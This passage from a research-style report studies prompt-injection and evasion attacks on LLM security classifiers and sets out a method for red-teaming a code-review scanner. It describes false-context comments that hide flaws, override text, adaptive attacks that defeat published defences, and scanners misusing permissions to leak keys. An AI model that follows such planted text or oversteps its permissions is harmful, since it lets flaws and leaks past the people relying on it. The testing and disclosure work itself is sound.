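The choice of model mattered at least as much as the defence. On the built pages, Llama with InjectDefuser failed more often than GPT-5 with the plain prompt. Much of GPT-5's improvement came from better general instructions, since the detailed prompt alone cut its failure rate to 10.1%.

Koide and colleagues measured false positives on 250 legitimate but little-visited websites. GPT-5's false positives differed by a single site. Gemma, however, wrongly flagged 63 of the 250, so some of its added resistance to attack probably came from classifying more sites as phishing.

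The test combined the layers, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The prompt layer lists "research", "education" and "demo" as excuses to distrust, and those are close to the stories in the test messages. A new story might work better for an attacker. The retrieval layer takes the brand from the title and description, where the attacker can write freely, and the prompt makes the list of domains optional by using the word "may".

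### LSABRE

Orenstein and Birman's defence, LSABRE, adds model calls to a bot detector. In its detection layer, several models vote on whether someone has tampered with an account's text. Accounts voted clean go straight to the original detector. For the rest, a prevention layer adds defensive instructions to the detector's prompt before it classifies the account.

One technique, called "known answer", is to ask the model to produce a particular phrase. If the reply lacks the phrase, something in the text has probably diverted the model.

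| Condition | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.900 | 0.929 | 12.9% |
| Attack, no defence | 0.725 | 0.561 | 11.1% |
| Attack, LSABRE | 0.862 | 0.855 | 13.0% |

The rows without LSABRE are averages of the Llama and Gemma results, excluding Mistral. LSABRE appears to restore about 80% of the lost recall with almost no increase in false positives over the clean run.

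The comparison is weaker than it looks because the middle row's figures include no injections. They exactly match the average of the 12 rewriting tests in the paper's appendix. Under the three injections, the same two models averaged an accuracy of 0.477 and a recall of 8%. The paper gives only an overall score for LSABRE, so it is impossible to tell how well LSABRE handles injection, the more damaging of the two attack types.

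Orenstein and Birman also built LSABRE from the components that had performed best in the earlier experiments. They describe no separate set of accounts for the final test. If they used the same 2,000 accounts to choose the components and to test LSABRE, its score is probably too high, because some components will have done well on those accounts by luck.

Some of the chosen components perform poorly on their own. Gemma's known-answer check flagged 92% of unaltered accounts as tampered with, and Mistral's version of the prevention step labelled 96.5% of genuine accounts as bots. A vote can outweigh a bad component, but the paper doesn't state the voting rule.

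When Orenstein and Birman repeated the clean test about six months later, Llama's accuracy had fallen from 0.908 to 0.849 and Gemma's from 0.8925 to 0.7945, which they think may be due to model updates. The average loss was about eight points with no attack, more than half of the 14 points that LSABRE regained.

### When the attacker can respond to the defence

According to the abstract, LSABRE is 86% accurate "even under strong adaptive adversarial attacks", but no attacker in the tests saw its verdicts and tried again. Most of the other defences had equally easy tests.

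| Defence | Could the attacker revise against it? | False positives with the defence on |
|---|---|---|
| LSABRE | No | 13.0% |
| InjectDefuser | No | 1.2% to 25.2% |
| Tags, filter and fixed output for logs | No | Not reported |
| Warning for malware | No | Not reported |
| Warnings and separate analysis for code | Yes | Not reported |
| Comment filter for code | No | Not reported |

In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tests, a fixed comment stating that a variable is safe got between 2.6% and 17.3% of flaws past the undefended detectors, while comments tailored to each detector's reasoning and then revised got at least 91.2% past. Part of that gap comes from having many more attempts. But revision also weakened the separate analysis, a defence that had looked good at first. OpenVul's failure rate with that defence rose from 18.3% on the original comments to 49.6% after five rounds of revision.

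Research on other LLM applications has reached similar conclusions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules) with methods tuned to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero.

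The drop isn't always so steep. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. For agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones up to half the time.

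*AutoDojo* (2026) found one defence, DRIFT, that held up fairly well against adaptive attacks. They more than doubled its failure rate, but only from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. In the same benchmark, PIGuard, which filters suspicious text, stopped every fixed attack but cut the agents' success at their real tasks by a quarter to a half, because it also removed content they needed. A security product that filtered its evidence as aggressively could remove signs of phishing along with the injected instructions.

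An adaptive attack that fails to break a defence does not necessarily show that the defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026) trains a model to resist injections and tests it against an automated attacker. In most configurations the attacker never succeeded, so it had no signal to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an adaptive attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such software can search a reply for a known password, but a similar check can't tell whether a security verdict of "benign" is correct.

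None of these tests attacked a security classifier, so their percentages don't apply directly to one. But they are good reason to treat the results for LSABRE, InjectDefuser and the log and malware defences as the protection to expect against an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence.

### False alarms in a real mailbox

Most of these experiments used equal numbers of malicious and legitimate items, or only malicious ones, so their results look better than they would in a real mailbox, where phishing is rare.

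Suppose 500 of 100,000 emails are phishing, and the product has the 93.7% recall and 3.8% false positive rate that GPT-4o-mini achieved with Litvak's best prompt.

| | Phishing | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 469 | 3,781 | 4,250 |
| Passed | 31 | 95,719 | 95,750 |

Precision is 469 / 4,250, or 11%, so about eight of every nine warnings are false. In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a share *p* of phishing,

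precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For half of the warnings to be correct at this recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.47%. A test on 250 legitimate items can barely measure a rate that low, because a single false positive produces a rate of 0.4%.

Litvak's revised prompt, which warned GPT-4o-mini that attackers can make domains match, raised the model's false positive rate to 8.2%. By the same formula, that means 4,378 more false alarms in this mailbox. The original prompt missed only about 31 phishing emails, so the revised one could catch at most that many more. The trade might still be worthwhile for a company that expects targeted attacks, but most would find the extra false alarms a heavy burden.

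Other recent systems are less precise to begin with. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) tested Jev and three LLMs on phishing emails. All four had recall above 92%, but precision was only 65% to 71%. Jev did best, with 98.0% recall and 71.4% precision. Its accuracy of 79.7% implies that about half the emails were phishing and that it wrongly flagged some 38% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, Jev would raise about 38,000 false alarms in the mailbox above, and its precision would be 1.3%.

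### Delay and tokens

With GPT-5, InjectDefuser took an average of 14.65 seconds per website, including 3.08 seconds of its own processing, separate from the model's. It added at least 573 tokens to the prompt, which cost about $0.00072, or $72 per 100,000 sites. The added cost is trivial, but the delay matters for a product that has to act while the page is open, because a visitor can type a password in less than 15 seconds.

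LSABRE probably needs much more computation. Its description lists six detection checks, and if each is a separate call, the product makes six calls before it classifies an account. Orenstein and Birman give formulas for cost and delay but no measured figures. For code, the separate analysis adds a full detector call, and the comment filter adds an LLM to assess every comment.

In Li and colleagues' tests, Jev answered in 0.7 seconds, while the LLMs took 4 to 24 seconds. However, Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the LLMs. Its speed also helps attackers, since an automated search for a successful attack ran about eight times faster against Jev.

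A product can reduce both delay and false alarms by sending the LLM fewer items, as Sublime does with its earlier scoring stage. Suppose a fast filter passes on 2,000 of the 100,000 emails, including 450 of the 500 phishing emails. At the same error rates, the LLM would flag 422 phishing emails and 59 legitimate ones, a precision of 88%. Precision would probably be lower in practice, because the LLM may be more likely to flag the legitimate emails that the filter passes on. At 14.65 seconds per email, processing time would fall from 407 hours to about eight, but the other 50 phishing emails would never reach the LLM.

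## How should the attack surface of such a product be studied?

Many of the experiments described so far have gaps that make their results hard to use. Some counted items that the model would have missed anyway, and others included no harmless items or gave the attacker only one try. Testers can avoid most of these problems by planning for them.

One such product is a code scanner that reviews pull requests. It reads each proposed change along with the rest of the project, reports flaws with a severity level, blocks the change if it finds a serious flaw, and can propose a repair. The tester wants to know how easily a contributor could get a flaw past it.

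### List the inputs and who writes them

The tester first lists every input that reaches the model and who can write each one. The earlier table of what a scanner reads is a starting point.

The vendor's documentation may not mention every input. A tester can check by putting a different made-up word in each field and searching the product's logs for those words. If a word never reaches the prompt, the software dropped or shortened that field. If a word turns up in a later scan, the product has stored it.

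McHugh recommends recording how text enters a product separately from whether it stays there. A contributor's sentence might enter through a pull request and remain in the scanner's notes long after the request is closed. A test that starts with a fresh copy of the product each time would miss this persistence.

### Describe the attacker

The tester then writes down what the attacker knows, how many tries the attacker gets and what the attack must not break. Pandey and Bhujang do this well in their log study, where the attacker can send traffic to a company's public servers but has no password and can't change stored log entries. The attacker knows that an LLM will read the logs but hasn't seen its prompt.

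Orenstein and Birman give their attacker a single try, arguing that a platform typically judges each account separately. This argument is hard to accept because an operator with a thousand bots can try a different text on each one and see which accounts survive.

Attackers differ in how many times they can try to get a flaw past a scanner. A stranger who contributes to a public project may get only a few tries before the maintainers become suspicious, while a dishonest supplier who has bought the same scanner can make hundreds in private. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks discussed below, notes that an adversary may revise a prompt until it works consistently. The tester should therefore report how many flaws get through after one, five and fifty tries, because a single success rate doesn't distinguish between these attackers.

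The altered code also has to compile, and the flaw has to remain exploitable. The tester can check this by running an exploit against every altered version in an isolated copy of the project. Without this check, a rewrite that accidentally repairs the flaw would count as a successful attack.

### Measure the scanner before attacking it

The clean baseline is the scanner's performance on flawed and harmless code changes that nobody has tampered with. Measuring it takes more than one run, because two scans of the same code can find different flaws.

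Suppose a scanner has an 80% chance of finding each of 100 flaws in any one run. The first run finds about 80. If the tester scans those 80 again without changing anything, the scanner will miss about 16 of them, which looks like an attack success rate of 20%.

The tester should attack only flaws that the scanner has already found, preferably in several runs. This excludes flaws that the scanner would usually miss. The scanner will still miss some flaws by chance, so the tester also needs to rescan the unaltered code during the attack test and compare the results with those for the altered code.

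The study should separately count the flaws that the scanner missed from the start, so that the customer can see how much an attacker could achieve without attacking the model.

### Add controls

If the scanner misses a flaw after the tester adds a false comment, it may have believed the comment. It may also have coped badly with the extra text, or missed the flaw by chance. Four kinds of added text, all about the same length and in the same place, help to separate these explanations:

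- **Neutral text**, such as a note about formatting, measures the effect of adding anything at all.
- **A blunt override** orders the scanner to report nothing.
- **A false context** claims, for example, that another part of the program already checks the visitor's input.
- **A true innocent explanation** uses the same words in a harmless version of the project, where the other part really does check the input.

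Researchers can easily leave out the version in which the comment's explanation is true, but comparing it with the false version shows whether the scanner checks the explanation. A scanner that accepts the explanation in both versions relies on the comment without checking it, while one that rejects it in both discards information that honest programmers provide.

The table gives invented results for 150 flawed changes, all of which the scanner had caught before, and 150 harmless ones.

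| Added text | Flawed changes missed | Harmless changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 30 |
| Neutral text | 6 | 31 |
| Blunt override | 5 | 52 |
| Explanation (false for the flawed changes, true for the harmless ones) | 48 | 12 |

The false explanation caused about 42 more misses than neutral text did, or 28% of the flawed changes. The override hid no flaws, so a tester who tried only overrides would have called this scanner safe. True explanations prevented 19 false alarms, which would return if a defence deleted all such explanations.

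### Include harmless items that contain attack text

In the invented results, the override made the scanner flag more harmless changes. Real projects sometimes contain the text of attacks for good reasons. A company that builds an AI assistant may keep examples of prompt injection in its test files, and a security newsletter may quote a phishing email in full. A product that treats every such example as an attack would annoy its most likely buyers with false alarms.

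Published tests often leave out benign items that contain planted text. Pandey and Bhujang planted text in every malicious log entry and left the benign entries untouched. A model that flagged every entry with planted text would have got a perfect score, even if it flagged many harmless entries in real use.

The harmless items can also be unrealistic in other ways. The legitimate emails in Litvak's main set contained no urgent language and no requests for verification or passwords, because his rules for generating them excluded these features. Nearly all (99.5%) greeted the recipient personally. Real companies do send urgent messages and ask customers to verify things, so a detector that flagged every such email would do better on this set than in a real mailbox.

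To test the scanner, the tester can put the same override in a test file that lists example attacks and in a comment beside a real flaw. The scanner should report the flaw and not flag the test file.

### Test the model and the whole product

Litvak found that a model's recall can depend heavily on its standing instructions, so testing the model alone can be very misleading. The same change to those instructions can also affect models very differently. When Litvak allowed models to block an email despite matching domains, the false positive rate rose by 2.6 percentage points for one model and by 65 for another.

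The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a false comment makes a scanner's model miss 50 of 100 flaws when the model is tested directly, but the finished product misses only 14. The product might be shortening long comments before the model reads them, or a second agent might be rechecking the verdict.

A tester who has only the final figure of 14 can't tell which part stopped the other attacks. If the shortening stopped them by accident, the next release might remove that protection without anyone noticing. Tests are therefore more useful if they record, for each attack, whether the text reached the model, whether it changed the first verdict and whether the final verdict was still wrong.

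A tester can also separately vary the seven parts of an attack in McHugh's model. In a scanner test, the *carrier* could be an ordinary pull request, and the *payload* could be a missing finding. The *delivery vector* is the field that brings the text into the product, and *concealment* hides the text from people or filters. A *context-break* makes the model act as if its original task or the inspected material has ended. *Privilege escalation* changes what the model will or can do. The *return channel* carries any results back to the attacker.

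Some parts can be empty, since an attacker who only wants a clean verdict may not need a return channel. If the tester moves a sentence from a comment to the pull request's description and changes nothing else, any consistent difference in the results comes from the new position. McHugh also recommends recording an expected range of success rates, because the same text may work in one run and fail in the next.

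### Score each kind of harm separately

A scanner can fail in several ways, and they don't all need the same remedy.

| Outcome | What to count | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | The report leaves out the planted flaw | Match the location and cause of the flaw, because a keyword might come from the attacker's comment |
| Lowered severity | The report includes the flaw but ranks it lower than before | Compare with the clean runs, and note whether the change would now pass |
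| Harmful repair | The proposed fix leaves the flaw, breaks something or adds another flaw | Run the project's tests and the exploit on the repaired code, and read every changed line |
| Stopped run | The scanner refuses, runs out of time or returns unusable output | Record whether the product blocks the change or lets it through, and what the run cost |
| Misused permissions | The scanner opens files, runs commands or sends out data that the task doesn't require | Plant fake passwords, and record commands and outgoing traffic |

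Adding these outcomes together would hide differences in how much harm they do. A scanner that stops on 20% of attacked changes and blocks those changes has a reliability problem, while one that approves 20% has let flaws into the program. Leaking a single publishing key could do more harm than either.

Studies should count lowered severity ratings separately, even if they are rare. Pandey and Bhujang recorded downgrades as well as benign labels, and found downgrades on fewer than 8% of malicious entries in every labelling test. But in the malware study by Choi and colleagues, downgrades were the main effect on two of the three models.

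Searching only for an exact copy of a fake password can miss misused permissions, because the model may alter the password, as in Microsoft's test of Claude Code. Recording which files the scanner opens can reveal the misuse earlier.

### How much a small test can prove

In Koide and colleagues' screenshot test, GPT-5 gave the wrong answer to the password question on eight of 40 phishing pages, or 20%. Forty pages are too few to pin down the true rate. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of

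(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here the interval runs from about 10% to 35%. A second model that failed on four or 12 of the pages might be no better or worse than GPT-5.

Finding no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Grok-3 missed none of the 189 reworded phishing emails in Hasan and colleagues' study. If its true failure rate on such emails were *q*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *q*)¹⁸⁹, which is still 5% when *q* is about 1.6%. In general, after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure.

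A low rate per try can also add up. When Hasan and colleagues added injections to the reworded emails, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9% of the results. If an attacker sent 100 variants, each with an independent 2.9% chance, the calculation used earlier for code comments gives the chance that at least one would get through:

1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Real tries aren't independent, though. Suppose Claude always misses a few particular emails and always catches the rest. The average miss rate could still be 2.9%, but 100 variants of an email that Claude always catches would all fail. But an attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next try, and may need far fewer than 100. The only reliable way to measure an attacker's chance of success is to let one make 100 tries on each of many items and count the items for which at least one try succeeds.

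The same dependence makes a test look larger than it is. If a tester tries ten comments on each of 20 flaws, there are 200 results but only 20 flaws. A standard estimate of the equivalent number of independent tests is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of tests per flaw and *ρ* measures how similar the results for one flaw are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.5, the 200 tests are worth only about 36. Adding more flaws would improve the estimate much more than adding more comments.

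Comparisons between defences need the same care. Pandey and Bhujang used 120 malicious entries in each test and reported an uncertainty of about ±7 to 9 percentage points for their main results. When they added the phrase filter, the success rate of false authority claims on labels rose from 15% to 22%, which could easily be chance. With a fixed output format the rate was 33%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

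### Why results expire

Orenstein and Birman repeated their clean test of the bot detectors after about six months. Gemma's accuracy had fallen by ten points, entirely because it missed more bots. Its recall fell from 86.5% to 64.9%, so it missed 216 more of the 1,000 bots, although nobody had attacked it.

Someone who tested a new attack at that point and compared the result with the old baseline would have blamed the attack for those 216 bots. The paper's injection results probably don't have this problem, because their false positive rates match the first clean run and differ from the retest.

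The cause of the drop is unclear. Orenstein and Birman suggest that the models were updated, but they ran the models on their own computer, where a model changes only if somebody installs a different version. A change in the software that runs the models or prepares the prompts could have had the same effect. Random variation is an unlikely explanation because they had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero.

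A tester can make such a drop easier to explain by recording the exact model version, the full prompt, the surrounding software's version and the date. Customers of a hosted scanner may not know when the vendor changes the model, so it helps to rerun a fixed set of clean and attacked changes after every announced update and at regular intervals in between.

### Why a simulation can't replace the test

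Calling a commercial model thousands of times costs money, so a tester may be tempted to simulate it. To find out how well this works, Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated log analyst without a language model. For each log entry, it produced a repeatable result at a rate based on earlier studies of prompt injection.

The simulation predicted that instruction overrides would hide 92% of malicious entries from an undefended analyst, but they hid none from the real GPT-4o-mini. The prediction was wrong because the simulation relied on the older studies, in which overrides had worked well.

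It got one result almost exactly right, predicting that for summaries, text imitating the end of the log would succeed 95% of the time, when the real rate was 96%. A tester who had checked only that case might have trusted the other predictions. Across the 16 labelling tests, however, the predictions were wrong by an average of 30 percentage points, and their correlation with the real results was only 0.22.

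Pandey and Bhujang recommend using such simulations to generate hypotheses. The simulations are also useful for finding mistakes in the test software before anyone pays for real model calls.

### Where the NIST, MITRE and OWASP frameworks fit

Several organisations publish lists of attacks on AI systems. A tester can use these lists to notice kinds of attack they have missed, but the lists can't show how often attacks succeed against a particular scanner.

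NIST, the US standards agency, published its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to an OECD summary, the taxonomy classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to damage a system's availability, integrity or privacy. It also covers the attacker's access and knowledge, so it is a good checklist for describing the attacker.

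NIST treats predictive AI, which covers conventional classifiers, separately from generative AI. An LLM scanner belongs in both groups, because it returns a verdict like a classifier but runs on a generative model. A tester who read only about generative AI would learn about prompt injection but could miss evasion, in which an attacker changes an item so that a classifier mislabels it.

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue of techniques called *ATLAS* (2026). Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are the broad aims of an attack. One of them, Defense Evasion, covers avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, the main subject here.

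*Input threats*, by OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, treats evasion, prompt injection and resource exhaustion as separate threats. The matches in this table are approximate.

| Attack class | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP input threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| False context | Indirect prompt injection or evasion | Indirect prompt injection or Evade AI Model | Prompt injection or evasion |
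| Rewrite | Evasion | Evade AI Model | Evasion |
| Availability | Attack on availability | Denial of AI Service or Cost Harvesting | AI resource exhaustion |

False context is the hardest attack to place in MITRE's categories. *Indirect* covers malicious prompts that reach a model through a separate data source, such as a website. *Evade AI Model* covers data that stops a model from correctly identifying what it has received, with malware detection given as an example. A false comment in a program could count as either. A tester who takes "prompt injection" to mean only commands would leave out false context, which was the most effective attack in several of the studies described earlier.

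ATLAS also describes an easily overlooked attack, Agentic Resource Consumption, in which text pushes an AI agent into needless, resource-intensive work. A scanner might still return the right verdict, so the tester needs to record the resources each run uses as well as its result.

MITRE gives each technique in ATLAS a maturity label. In the July release, Cost Harvesting is only "Feasible", Denial of AI Service is "Demonstrated" and training data poisoning is "Realized". The labels can help a tester decide what to try first, but they can change quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a test plan should name the release it is based on. They also describe the first playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, which start with prompt injection against company chatbots and let the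 user choose the model. A tester would have to adapt them for a scanner, where the attacker writes the code under review and never interacts with the model directly.

OWASP's best-known guide is the Top 10 for LLM applications. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) compared expert opinion with data from thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection ranks first, excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs) third, and unbounded consumption sixth.

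OWASP ranks prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk, but it wouldn't be in the top ten if the ranking used recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be true, but the low count could also mean that few attackers have tried or that victims haven't noticed. The ranking is a reason to test for prompt injection, but it doesn't show how likely a given scanner is to be attacked.

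OWASP's main advice is to design the rest of the system on the assumption that planted text will eventually get past the model's instructions. A tester can apply this, without having to find a prompt that works, by replacing the scanner's model with a stand-in that always does what the attacker wants. If the stand-in can read a publishing key and post it in a comment, the product has a serious problem, however well the real model resists injection. The test can't measure how often the real model would give a wrong verdict, because the stand-in always gives one.

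### Permission, disclosure and what to withhold

Testing somebody else's product requires permission. A customer may own the code under review, but the scanner runs on the vendor's computers, and the customer's contract may not allow attacks on the scanner. The tester and the vendor should agree in writing on which accounts and projects to use, how many requests to send and whom to call if something goes wrong. Alexopoulos and colleagues worked in private copies of real projects, which kept the flawed changes away from the projects' users.

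The agreement also needs a rule for when to stop testing. A simple test can reach much further than planned, as the CodeRabbit break-in showed. A tester who unexpectedly reaches another customer's data should stop, keep only enough evidence to prove the problem, and report it at once.

Test items that leave the test environment can be mistaken for real attacks. Some of the hidden characters that Microsoft found in customers' email came from researchers, and a malware sample on a public scanning service may also be somebody's experiment. A tester who keeps a list of hashes, short codes calculated from each file, can identify the items later without adding a label that the model might read.

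A report to the vendor should include the product's version and settings, the date, the smallest example that causes the failure, and the results of the controls. The vendor can then reproduce the problem and tell a real weakness from ordinary variation between runs.

Some problems have a clear fix, such as the Claude Code flaw, which Anthropic repaired within a week. A model's tendency to be misled by false explanations is harder to fix, and the vendor may only be able to make it less common. Waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing, so the tester and the vendor should agree on a publication date at the start. McHugh's company, Preamble, told OpenAI about prompt injection in May 2022 and published its account that September, but there is still no complete fix.

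Researchers also have to decide how much of an attack to publish. Pandey and Bhujang printed short examples but left out details that would help someone get past a specific commercial product. Orenstein and Birman released their code and rewritten tweets so that others can check their work. The risk is fairly low because Orenstein and Birman had set up the detectors themselves, using small, old models. Publishing wording refined against a scanner now on sale would give attackers text they could use right away.

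McHugh suggests sharing structured records of attacks instead of the full prompts. For the scanner, a record could give the version, the test date, and the result that a code comment with a false claim about an input check hid 48 of 150 flaws. Other vendors could write their own test from that description. But outsiders couldn't confirm the original result without the exact text, so the tester should let trusted reviewers see it on request.

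Some test items should stay private even after the vendor has fixed the problem. Once they are public, a vendor may train its next model on them or add their wording to a filter. The scanner would then pass the old test but still fail when the same false claim is worded differently.
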